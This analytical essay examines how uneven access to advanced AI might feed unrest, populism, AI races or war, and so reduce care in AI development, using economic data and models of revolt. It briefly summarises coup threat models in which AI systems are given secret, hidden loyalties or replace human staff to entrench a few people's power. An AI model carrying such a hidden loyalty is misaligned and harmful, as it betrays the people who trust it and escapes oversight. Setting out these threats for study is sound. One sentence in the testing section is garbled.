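# Uneven Access to Advanced AI as a Cause of Unrest, Conflict and Unsafe Development

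## The claim and the links it depends on

Advanced artificial intelligence could bring a great deal of income and power, much of which could go to a few firms, groups or states. People and governments that miss out may resent or fear this, which could lead to unrest at home or conflict between countries. Such conflict could make AI developers less careful at a time when their mistakes would do serious harm.

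*Core views on AI safety* (2023), from Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, comes closest to stating this worry in full. Anthropic expected rapid AI progress to disrupt employment, the wider economy and the balance of power within and between nations. It thought these disruptions could be catastrophic in themselves and could also make it harder to build AI "in careful, thoughtful ways". Anthropic attributed them to the speed of progress, which is a broader cause than uneven access. Fast enough change could put people out of work and frighten governments even if everybody held an equal share in the AI companies, so anyone who blames uneven access has to show that it adds to the disruption.

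The claim breaks into three links:

1. Uneven access to AI creates grievance among people who have less of it, or fear among those who expect to fall behind.
2. Grievance or fear becomes unrest, populist politics, a race to build AI first, or war.
3. The unrest, politics, racing or war makes AI development less careful.

Populism is left-wing or right-wing politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. An AI race is a competition in which developers or states gain by being first and may cut safety work to move faster.

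Any of the links can fail while the others hold. People may not mind a gap if their own lives are improving, and a country can have months of riots without any engineer skipping a safety test. If, purely for illustration, each link had an even chance of holding once the one before it held, all three would hold one time in eight.

Careless development can also happen without the chain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warned that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom that makes AI's risks more acute. Firms would feel that pressure even in a calm and equal society, so conflict matters to the claim only if it adds to the pressure.

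Other writers have described parts of this chain. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classes mass unemployment from automation as a first-order effect and the political instability that might follow as a second-order effect. Chin also sketches a path on which an AI race raises tension between states until an incident sets off a war. That path ends with the war and includes no further effect on AI development. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, briefly connect societal risks back to development. They count concentrated power and mass unemployment among AI's "systemic" risks, and add that systemic pressures can encourage developers to rush a system's release.

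### Four senses of access

People who argue about "access to AI" often slide between different things. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, noticed the same slippage in talk of "democratising" the technology. They separated wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, a wider spread of its profits and a wider say in its governance. Ownership settles a good deal of the governance question in practice, since whoever owns a model, or the machines it runs on, can decide who may use it and can later withdraw permission. For a claim about resentment and fear, then, four senses of access matter:

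- **Using AI:** being able to give a model questions or tasks, at some level of quality and price.
- **Building AI:** being able to train a model or change one substantially. This takes skilled staff, data and compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI.
- **Owning AI:** holding the models, the companies or the compute.
- **Earning from AI:** receiving income from it, whether as profit, dividends, wages or tax revenue.

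Access is uneven when people, firms or states differ greatly in any of these.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are public.

A country whose schools, clinics and small firms all rely on open-weight models from abroad makes wide use of AI. It may still have no company able to train a frontier model, no large data centre and no shareholders in the firms that own either, and it earns only what its own businesses make with the tools. Clare, Manning and Dennis report in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, yet most nations could end up relying on foreign systems while having little influence over their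 development. People in such a country can disagree about whether it has a grievance. A shopkeeper with a free and useful assistant may be quite content, while the defence ministry may be alarmed.

There are other cases in which someone has access to AI in one sense but not another. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, describes countries that have to rent chips from a handful of rich nations. A firm in such a country might build a model without owning any of the hardware behind it. Seger and colleagues describe a case in which few people would use a system but many could benefit. An AI system for discovering drugs could also be used to find toxins, and very few people need to operate it. A small licensed group could run the system, and anyone who needed the resulting medicines could have them. By contrast, an office worker may use AI every day while her employer uses it to hold down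 her pay.

AI use can spread quickly while a few companies own the technology, so evidence about use does not settle a complaint about ownership, or the reverse. Resentment within a country probably depends more on who earns from AI and who owns it than on who uses it, while fear between states probably depends on who can build it. These are guesses about the first link, and they need to be tested against the evidence.

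### What counts as conflict, and as care

Safety-relevant conflict is unrest, rivalry or war that changes how carefully people develop or deploy AI. For example, an army that is losing a war might field an untested targeting system. A riot over job losses is not safety-relevant if every laboratory keeps working as before, however much harm the riot does. Conflict can also make people more careful, as when protesters push a legislature to require tests.

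This argument assumes that careful development reduces the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they choose to or have to hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei rejected comparing AI development to a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If the risk were fixed, unrest could not raise it, and the third link would fail.

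In practice, careful development consists largely of four things. One is testing before release. In Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*|

Under the proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a certain compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block the release of any model that failed.

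Another is secure storage. A model's parameters are a file, and a thief who copies the file has the model. Seger and colleagues note that Meta gave the parameters of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had leaked them and anyone could download them.

Developers can also delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's announcement that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment (how well its aims match those its developers intend) and the security of its parameters. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Delaying puts a developer at a greater disadvantage when the race is closer.

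Finally, there is outside inspection by people who do not answer to the developer's management. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists principles Amodei wants in law, including auditing and evaluators who work inside a company with access similar to its employees'.

These practices take time or money or require giving up some secrecy, and all three are harder to spare in a conflict. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes how civil wars, proxy wars and other wars that do not set great powers directly against each other might weaken these practices. Commanders short of time and resources may field a system before anyone has made it safe. Officials short of staff may hand intelligence work and decision-making to AI systems, and failures are harder to notice and stop in the confusion of war. The paper calls this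 the most speculative part of its analysis and gives a good reason to doubt it, which is that armies like weapons that behave predictably. Much depends on how much speed or capability they would have to give up for a safety measure.

This argument is also in tension with the first link, which attributes grievance to narrow access. The argument works only if smaller states or armed groups get highly capable AI, which requires access to spread. The two can both be true, for instance if a few firms own the most capable models while slightly weaker open-weight models are available everywhere, but a more equal world would not necessarily be safer in every respect.

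### The route at home and the route abroad

On the domestic route, the actors are workers, voters, companies and their own government, and the usual motive is grievance. People lose work or see others grow rich, and they protest or vote for a party that promises to punish the elite. They may direct their anger at something other than its cause. Amodei, for example, reads hostility to data centres as largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI. The last step, from anger to unsafe development, is the hardest to explain, because voters who are angry at AI companies have no evident reason to want less testing. It is easier to imagine an indirect effect, such as a new government dismantling the agency that inspects models, or companies under attack becoming more secretive and shutting outsiders out.

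Between states, the motive is more often fear, and the access that matters is the ability to build and own frontier models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) starts from the belief that the first country to build AI far beyond human ability might dominate the rest. A government that believes this has reason to race and to treat safety rules as a handicap. It might even consider preventive war, an attack made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. Racing leads directly to unsafe development, because it already means spending less time on safety. Rendall and colleagues are not certain that fear would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss such AI as science fiction, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Growth from AI might also ease tensions by making resources less scarce.

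The routes can combine when a government is under pressure at home and looks for advantage abroad. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes one way this could happen. Rich countries struggle to pay for their welfare commitments, which Carvalho thinks is partly behind the recent surge of populism. Their politicians badly need growth and also face foreign rivals, so they give AI developers a separate legal and regulatory sphere. The companies then grow larger and closer to the security services, and ownership becomes more concentrated. That would add to the reasons for public resentment at home and fear among rivals abroad.

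### Two rival views

Concentration may produce quiet domination instead of revolt. Carvalho argues that elites have so far needed other people as workers and soldiers, and that capable AI and robots would end that need and the reason to make concessions. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make the related point that dictators could have AI systems carry out key functions of the state. If this is right, the second link fails within countries, because people's real grievances would not lead to revolt. Domination would be a different danger from unrest and would call for different remedies.

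The other view accepts that uneven access causes unrest but disputes that unrest makes AI development less safe. A public that distrusts AI companies may demand testing, inspection and delay, which would make development safer. Carvalho's history offers a partial precedent. The industrial revolution brought upheaval and the threat of socialist revolution, and governments responded by building welfare states. This shows that frightened governments can reform, but the reforms in that case provided pensions and schools and did not make machines safer.

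### What the evidence can show

No single kind of evidence covers the whole chain. Measurements can establish how large a gap in access is, but not whether anyone minds it. A formal model shows what follows from its assumptions, but not whether they are true of real governments. Studies of earlier economic shocks can sometimes isolate the effect of lost jobs on votes, though Carvalho warns that earlier automation may be a poor guide to AI. Surveys and experiments record what people think or choose in a limited setting, and people may act differently in a crisis. Recent political events and the record of companies and states concern AI itself, but several pressures act at once, and a company that cut a test during a period of unrest might have cut it anyway. Expert exercises can cover situations that have not yet occurred, but they produce judgements rather than observations. Chin puts no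 probabilities on the pathways, and Kempkey and colleagues say that their ratings concern the direction of an effect and not its size.

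## How unevenly AI and its gains are spread

AI has reached poorer countries much faster than earlier technologies did, and the gap in use is closing in some places. The gap in ownership is far wider, because a small number of companies in a few countries control the most advanced models and the machines that run them.

### Use across countries

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* estimates that the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. By contrast, middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch in late 2022. Those countries hold about three-quarters of the world's people, so use per person was still well below that in rich countries. Traffic figures also don't show which version of the model people had or whether it helped them.

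The size of the gap among firms depends on what counts as adoption. The World Bank finds that adoption by firms in developing countries has surged to match the US rate, but also that developing countries still lag in adopting AI, with wider gaps in complex uses and between small and large firms. Part of this discrepancy may arise because a shop that translates messages with a chatbot and a bank that runs its lending through AI can both count as adopters.

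Many people lack what they need to use AI at all. In Sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools have no reliable electricity, more than two-thirds have no dependable internet, and nearly nine in ten ten-year-olds cannot read a simple text. Even where people can use AI tools, the tools may not suit local conditions. One medical tool in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because its developers had trained it on data from high-income countries.

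The risk to jobs is greater in rich countries. The World Bank (2026) estimates that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, puts 14.2% of jobs there at risk of automation, against 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries. The shares of jobs that AI could make notably more productive are much closer, at 18.7% and 16.2%. If people turn against AI because they lose work, resentment should be strongest in the countries that use it most. Countries that earn part of their income from call centres and back-office work for foreign clients are an exception, since AI already automates some of that work.

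Estimates of this kind start from AI exposure, meaning how far a job's tasks overlap with what AI can do or is used for. Exposure is only a rough guide to how much workers use AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash*, describes a St. Louis Fed working paper based on a survey of nearly 14,000 US workers about which tasks they used AI for. Exposure scores explained only about half the variation in adoption. The scores predicted that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 16.8% did, because privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes made them cautious.

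### Who can build AI, and who owns the machines

Few countries could pay to build a frontier model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, estimates in *Our latest work* that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The compute used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), so the price of building a frontier model will rise while a country saves for it.

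China has the money and electricity but is short of chips, partly because of US export controls. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI sites, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to identify the type, size and number of cooling units, and from these estimated how much heat the buildings could shed and therefore how much power the computers could draw. They then assumed that the working buildings were filled with chips in line with Huawei's estimated sales, allowing four months from sale to installation. They estimated that the site had computing capacity equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of comparison. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times that capacity.

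Cottier and Bye's estimate has a wide 90% interval, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, which would put Horinger at about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2 if their figure for Colossus 2 is right. They also compared only two sites, rather than the two countries, and thought two other Chinese data centres might match or slightly exceed Horinger. Still, a comparison of manufacturers gives a similar impression. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiplied the performance of each company's chips by the number produced and put Huawei's total compute output at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

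The gap between the largest sites may also be growing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, less than double its present size. Epoch AI finds that the world record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Who can use an AI supercomputer depends on more than where it is and who owns it. Epoch AI lists SpaceX's AI division as the owner of Colossus 1, an earlier site, and Anthropic as its user. Even a leading developer can depend on a competitor's hardware, though Anthropic's revenue gives it bargaining power that a start-up in a small country lacks.

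AI development looks more evenly spread if it includes adapting models that others have released. The World Bank finds that AI-related activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, is only slightly lower in middle-income countries than in high-income ones. Developers in Latin America and Southeast Asia have adapted open models to local languages. This gives them useful products and some independence, though not frontier models of their own.

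### Use within the United States

In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily, according to the Gallup report *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026). *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28% used it at least once a week, based on a two-year study in which Gallup took part. Adoption is lower among firms. Census Bureau figures reported by Fortune in December 2026 show that a quarter of US businesses use AI, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do.

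AI use differs sharply by education. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, a speech on AI and inequality, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) cited the Fed's household survey for 2025, which found that 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, against 10% of those with a high-school education or less. The economists Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, found a smaller gap between political parties. In late 2025, 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly, and the difference disappeared once the economists accounted for education, industry and occupation. Their survey defined AI broadly, as a computer doing or enhancing a task that a person normally performs, so some respondents may have counted tools such as spellcheckers.

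AI use also varies by region. Brookings reports that Microsoft researchers found high adoption of ChatGPT in coastal cities and lower adoption in the South, Appalachia and the Midwest. *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (Frazier, 2026) recounts a similar conclusion by The Washington Post in August 2026, that richer people in more affluent areas use AI more, while disadvantaged regions have lagged.

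None of this shows that AI made anyone better off. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, reports that users are more likely to hold good jobs already. The St. Louis Fed paper, however, found that age, education and occupation were weak predictors of whether someone would adopt AI, and that having spent time experimenting with it mattered much more. This is consistent with the education gap if graduates in office jobs have more chances to experiment, in which case an employer could narrow the gap fairly cheaply by giving other workers time to do the same.

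### Who gets the profits and the pay

Wealth was very concentrated before AI arrived. According to Barr, the poorer half of US households hold less than 3% of the country's wealth and the richest tenth hold 59%. Share ownership matters most here because analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley expect AI-related companies to supply nearly 40% of the earnings growth of the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, this year and next. Lichtenberg, citing the same bank's research, reports that the top fifth of earners own 87% of directly held shares and mutual funds.

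Share ownership changes who is at risk from AI. Well-paid graduates are the most exposed to AI, and median pay in highly exposed occupations is $97,000, more than double that in the least exposed. But the top fifth of earners own shares worth six times their yearly pay. Morgan Stanley calculated that a 4% rise in such a household's shares would make up for a 1% fall in its pay. That rise would be worth about 24% of a year's pay, enough to cover the loss for 24 years. The bottom 40% of earners own shares worth slightly less than one year's pay, so by the same arithmetic they would need a rise of about 25%.

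The evidence on wages is weaker. Economists at the investment firm Apollo used Anthropic's records of what people do with Claude to sort 321 US occupations by AI use, then compared pay growth before and after 2023. Real wage growth was 6.7 percentage points slower in the occupations with the most AI use than in those with the least, with no significant change in employment. Wage growth slowed most for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, by 10.7 points, while the best-paid quarter saw no significant effect. Apollo estimated the lost pay at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

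However, only 11 of the 321 occupations counted as highly exposed, so a few unusual jobs could change the result substantially. Claude's users may also differ from users of other companies' AI, and interest rates and hiring changed around 2023 for reasons unrelated to AI. Other research is mixed. Bloom and Makridis cite US payroll data in which employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell relative to others in the most exposed occupations. They also cite a Danish study that found chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours over two years, and a US study that found modest gains in both jobs and wages.

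High profits are poor evidence that AI's gains have gone to owners. US corporate margins were close to their post-war peak in the second quarter of 2026, but Morgan Stanley attributed the rise to firms raising prices while their costs barely changed. Fortune reports that economists at the Bank of America Institute found recent productivity gains going to profits while labour's share of national income fell. We would expect that pattern if AI were enriching shareholders, but it could have other causes.

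### The newest models

Surveys of whether people use AI count users of a free chatbot and users of the best existing model alike. The research group Caribou points out that two users of the same brand may get different models depending on how they pay. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) describes a class of "frontier users" with better tools, earlier access and hundreds of hours of practice.

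Some models are unavailable to most people at any price. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is less guarded, and only organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for it. The restriction widens the gap in use, but it exists for safety, since giving everyone the less guarded version could well make the world more dangerous.

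Developers also keep stronger models to themselves than the ones they sell. GeekRadar reported that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, in December 2026. Outsiders can see such results but cannot easily measure how far ahead the internal model is. Barr notes that AI can speed up AI development, which could give the leading firms an unprecedented advantage. Rival states may therefore find it hardest to measure the gap that matters most to them.

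### Falling prices and the "token divide"

The falling price of AI is a strong argument that access to it will even out. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

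Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall in prices. Zhu matched 21,024 posted prices to a single scale of capability built from benchmark scores, and estimated that the price of a given capability across the whole market fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with no fall in the last six months. Zhu had too little data to establish any decline in the price of a completed task.

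Both studies can be right because they measure different things. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that is good enough, so their figure describes a buyer who is content with last year's performance and always switches to the best deal. Zhu's index covers the range of models on sale, using list prices, which leave out discounts. The average list price rose slightly because new and better models enter at prices close to those of the models they surpass. Buyers will soon get last year's best model for almost nothing but have to keep paying for this year's best.

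In Roodman and Bye's data, the price of a newly reached level of AI performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only about fivefold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up. During that period, richer users have access to AI that others cannot afford.

AI bills have not fallen with prices. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, and a model that works for hours on its own uses a great many. Fortune (2026) reports that Uber used up its AI budget for the year in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. The cap comes to $18,000 a year, more than the average income per person in any country that the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income.

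Several writers therefore expect a "token divide", in which nearly everyone has some AI but the rich can afford far more of it. Wheeler (2026) argues in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* that falling prices alone will not close it. A writer in Asia Times (2026) thinks token rationing is breaking the pattern set by email and broadband, which began as workplace privileges and became universal. Frazier gives the example of eviction cases, where landlords usually have lawyers and tenants usually do not. Large law firms are now building their own AI systems, while people who represent themselves are unsure whether they may use AI at all.

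The same example can support the opposite conclusion. Frazier cites a study in which law professors preferred AI's answers to complex legal questions over other professors' answers 75% of the time. A tenant whose AI had even a modest share of that ability would be much better off than one with no lawyer and no AI. It would still be a problem if the landlord won by using a more expensive system. The token-divide argument is therefore strongest where people compete directly, as in court or in business, and weakest where they only need an answer, as when a farmer wants to identify a crop disease.

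Open-weight models limit how long a company can charge a premium. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. However, Fortune (2026) reported in September that only 3.6% of businesses on the payments platform Ramp used open-source or Chinese models. Companies may also become less willing to release their models openly. The World Bank finds that the open share of newly released notable models has declined steadily since 2020.

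### Why equal use need not mean equal income

Several trials suggest that AI helps weaker workers most. In one that Barr describes, college-educated professionals wrote short reports or analyses, first unaided and then with AI. Average time fell by 40%, quality rose by 18%, and those who had done worst unaided improved most. Bloom and Makridis describe a similar result from a large US customer-support operation, where an AI assistant raised productivity by a double-digit percentage, mainly among novices.

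These trials measured output within a job, but pay also depends on other things. Suppose every clerk in a city gets the same AI assistant and finishes ten hours' work in six. A self-employed clerk with plenty of customers can take the four hours off or use them for more paid work. An employed clerk's manager decides whether the saved time becomes more output, a shorter day or a smaller staff. If every firm makes the same saving, competition may lower the price of clerical work, which benefits customers. The company that owns the assistant collects a fee in each case, and if the company is foreign, its profit leaves the country. If it has few competitors, it can raise the fee enough to take much of the saving.

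Share ownership could keep incomes unequal even if AI raised every worker's wages by the same amount. Suppose AI adds $100 to US income, with half going to workers in equal amounts and half to shareholders in proportion to the shares they own today. The top fifth of earners would get $10 of the wages and $43.50 of the profits. That is 53.5% of the gain, slightly more than the 52% of all income that, by Barr's figures, the highest-earning fifth of households already receives. The split is invented and ignores taxes, pension funds and foreign shareholders, but it shows how the economy could remain about as unequal as it is now even if everybody used AI equally well.

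## Models of when inequality leads to revolt

People can resent the owners of AI for years without revolting, because a revolt is dangerous and destroys part of what the rebels hope to win. In *Our Argument*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) set out an influential theory of when people revolt anyway. They start with a country where a small, rich elite governs and the poorer majority cannot vote but occasionally organises well enough to threaten the government by sheer numbers.

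### The revolution condition

The theory compares what citizens have now with what they would have after a revolt. Acemoglu (2024), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lecture slides, gives the mathematics. Let Y be the country's yearly output, N the number of citizens and θ the elite's share of income. The citizens get the rest, so each has (1 − θ)Y/N. A revolt always succeeds in this model, but it permanently destroys a share μ of output. The citizens then divide what remains equally and the elite gets nothing, so each citizen has (1 − μ)Y/N. A revolt pays if

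(1 − μ)Y/N > (1 − θ)Y/N, which simplifies to θ > μ.

In words, citizens gain from a revolt when the elite's share of income is larger than the share of output the revolt would destroy.

Suppose output is 100, and a revolt would destroy half of it and leave the citizens with the other half. If the elite takes 30%, the citizens have 70 and would lose by revolting, so they do not. If AI profits raise the elite's share to 60%, the citizens have 40, and a revolt could raise that to 50, a gain of a quarter.

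This can happen even if citizens become richer. If AI also doubled output to 200, their 40% would be worth 80, more than the 70 they started with, but a revolt would now bring them 100. In this model, growth alone does not remove the threat of revolt, because it also increases what citizens would get by revolting.

AI could also change how much a revolt destroys. Rebels can go on farming land they seize, but to run a seized data centre they need electricity, replacement chips and skilled staff. If a revolt would destroy 70% of output, an elite share of 60% would no longer justify one. Where foreigners own the AI, rebels may be unable to seize its profits at all. The condition therefore concerns who owns AI and earns from it, and it fits best where the owners and their machines are inside the country.

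### Why elites offer transfers, and then the vote

An elite facing a revolt can buy it off with transfers. In Acemoglu's model, however, citizens can organise only in some years, and in the other years the elite has no reason to share anything. The citizens know this, so they discount any promise of future transfers.

In the example, whether citizens revolt depends on whether redistribution is permanent. Suppose the elite make up a tenth of the population, and taxes waste a share of output equal to half the square of the tax rate. The citizens' favourite tax would then be about 56%. If it were permanent, it would raise their income from 40 to about 54, more than the 50 they would get from a revolt. But suppose a threat arises only one year in five, and citizens value next year's income at 90% of this year's. If they receive transfers only in the threatening years, their income is equivalent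 to a steady 44 or so, and they would do better to revolt.

Acemoglu also considers citizens who punish a broken promise by revolting at the next opportunity. This threat lets the elite credibly promise more, but still only up to a limit.

The vote solves the problem because it lets citizens set taxes even in years when there is no threat of revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey, the British prime minister, who told Parliament in 1831 that he opposed universal suffrage and wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". His reform gave working people very little, but it won over their middle-class allies and left the workers too weak to object. An elite may therefore not have to satisfy everybody to prevent a revolt.

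The elite can also use force. In the example, democracy would cost the elite about 49% of its income every year, while it would have to pay for repression only in the threatening years. It would choose repression even if that took its entire income in those years. This is partly because repression never fails in the model, which real governments cannot count on. Even without that assumption, greater inequality makes democracy more expensive for the elite, which will then pay more to avoid it. Acemoglu concludes that democracy emerges at intermediate levels of inequality, because nobody threatens revolt when inequality is low and the elite uses force when it is very high.

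These models describe countries without free elections, so they apply more directly to China than to the United States, where people who want a share of AI profits can vote to tax those profits.

### How automation changes the choice

*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) presents a newer model in which automation is the source of the inequality. Workers decide whether to join a revolt without knowing exactly how strong the government is. The government's chance of survival rises with wages and falls as the owners of capital earn more. Each firm automates to save money and ignores its own small contribution to the risk that the government falls.

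In this model, a government that served only the owners of capital would hold automation back if it had no other way of protecting them. Its chance of survival is proportional to wages divided by capital income. The owners' expected income is that chance multiplied by capital income, so capital income cancels out and the government serves the owners best by maximising workers' wages. Acemoglu and colleagues mention the Roman emperor Vespasian, who reportedly rewarded an engineer for a cheap way of moving columns but refused to use it because the poor needed the work.

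This restraint disappears when the government can repress. As automation shrinks workers' share of income, the transfers needed to keep them loyal grow, while repression in the model always takes the same share of output. Unless the threat of revolt is quite weak, an economy that keeps accumulating capital ends in repression, though it may begin with generous transfers. In one of the paper's simulations, the government switches to repression even though this uses up 65% of output.

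Acemoglu and colleagues note that AI surveillance could make repression cheaper. With that simulation's settings, cutting the cost of repression from 65% to 30% of output would halve the threat level at which it begins in a rich economy. In a version of the model that starts with democracy, the owners support a coup once taxes pass a certain level. In the long run, the same fall in cost would lower that level from about two-thirds of income to about one-third. The basic result also holds if firms keep inventing new jobs for people.

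The model's results depend heavily on the fixed cost of repression. Acemoglu and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that a government needs a trained army and police force before it can repress anyone. However, watching and controlling a population could cost much more when most people have lost their jobs than when most people work. The model also treats owners and workers as separate groups, although many people in rich countries are both.

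Neither model includes strikes, which do much less damage than revolution. A strike stops production without destroying the means of production, so workers can use one to get a better deal and then go back to work. But a strike gives workers no leverage if AI can do their jobs. AI could therefore give people more reason to revolt while removing the milder threat that has often won them concessions.

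### Domination without unrest

Several writers think people's loss of bargaining power would outweigh their grievance. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a future AI economy with states that live off oil or minerals, which often neglect their citizens because their revenue does not depend on them. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring beginners and then lay off workers at higher and higher levels. As more income comes from AI, governments and firms would lose their reason to pay for schools, wages or welfare. The result could be anything from a slow fall in labour's share of income to a coup.

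The comparison with oil states points to a real incentive, the same one Carvalho described, but it is imperfect because some oil states are generous to their citizens and some have had revolutions.

Rulers have also needed soldiers, who can refuse to shoot. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that even dictators rely on other people to hold power, and that AI able to outperform top experts in weapons, strategy and hacking could remove this dependence. They describe three dangers:

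- leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them;
- somebody could build a secret loyalty into a system that others trust;
- a few people could keep the most powerful capabilities for themselves.

Access to advanced AI is extremely uneven when only a handful of people have it and even their own colleagues do not. Davidson and colleagues think the people most likely to use such access to plot a coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects. A coup of this kind does not depend on popular anger, and the public might be powerless to resist once it has happened.

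*A Framework for Understanding the Convergence of Geopolitical Fragmentation* (2026) predicts a "neo-feudal" order that could be uniquely resistant to revolution, because autonomous weapons, surveillance and propaganda would need no human cooperation. Owners might pay everyone a basic income, but only enough to prevent unrest. This prediction assumes that AI systems can run the entire apparatus of control, including its repairs and electricity supply. If any step still needs people, those people have some leverage.

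Domination can also come about through ordinary politics. *AI's Economic Peril* (Bell and Korinek, 2023) describes a feedback loop in which inequality weakens democracy and a weakened democracy then does less about inequality. Their summary for Brookings, *AI's economic peril to democracy* (2024), traces this to elite influence and corruption, but also to populism and public discontent. Their account is therefore only partly one of quiet domination, because people may vote out of anger and still end up with less say.

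Acemoglu's slides formally model how an elite influences politics. Its members spend money on political power as long as another dollar brings in more than a dollar. Democracy gives citizens an advantage, but the elite spends more to offset it, and under the model's assumptions the offset is complete. The elite is more likely to get its way when it has more to gain and fewer members, since each member then keeps a larger share of the benefit. A few very profitable AI companies would fit that description well. But Acemoglu shows that the result changes if democracy limits what the elite's money can buy.

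Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, expects AI to raise social tension in advanced democracies but thinks economic growth and capable governments may soften the effects. This is plausible where governments can still tax AI profits and voters can still remove governments, but much less plausible after a coup.

Revolt and domination could also come at different times. For some years, AI might take enough jobs to cause serious anger while police forces, armies and power stations still depended on people who could refuse orders. A government that feared revolt might then rush automated policing into service before anyone had checked it for errors or hidden loyalties. None of these models includes that step, but it is one way unrest could make the use of AI less careful.

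### Expectations and organisation

In the models so far, citizens decide whether to revolt by comparing incomes. The political scientist Ted Robert Gurr instead started from anger in *Why Men Rebel* (1970). He argued that people rebel because of relative deprivation, the gap between what they believe they are entitled to and what they think they can get. The gap can open when people lose what they have, when their hopes rise faster than their incomes, or when a long improvement suddenly stops.

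AI could cause any of these forms of relative deprivation. A translator may lose most of her clients. A clerk whose pay has not changed may hear AI executives promise abundance and wonder why he has seen none of it. A graduate who trained as a programmer during a boom may find that companies no longer hire beginners, and may be angrier than a farm labourer who has always been poorer. If Gurr was right, a country's overall inequality is a poor guide to who will rebel.

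Anger still has to become organised, as Gurr recognised. Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North‐Korea?*, criticises Acemoglu and Robinson for inferring what a group will do from what would benefit the group. In a country of 50 million, one more rebel makes almost no difference to the outcome. People who stay at home would share in the gains of a successful revolt without risking prison, so a revolt may never start even if everyone wants it.

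Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge this problem, which is why the threat of revolt in their model comes and goes, but their model doesn't explain how people overcome it. Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr get around it by assuming that people value having taken part in a successful movement. Some people do, but it is unclear how many.

Workers who lose their jobs to AI may find it especially hard to organise. An article in The New Republic argues that AI eliminates their roles before they can form a shared identity, and that technology workers were never keen on unions. Factory workers met at the same gate every morning, but a freelance illustrator who loses commissions may not know anyone else in the same position. However, office workers tend to have education, contacts and some savings, which help in running a campaign.

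### Telling the models apart

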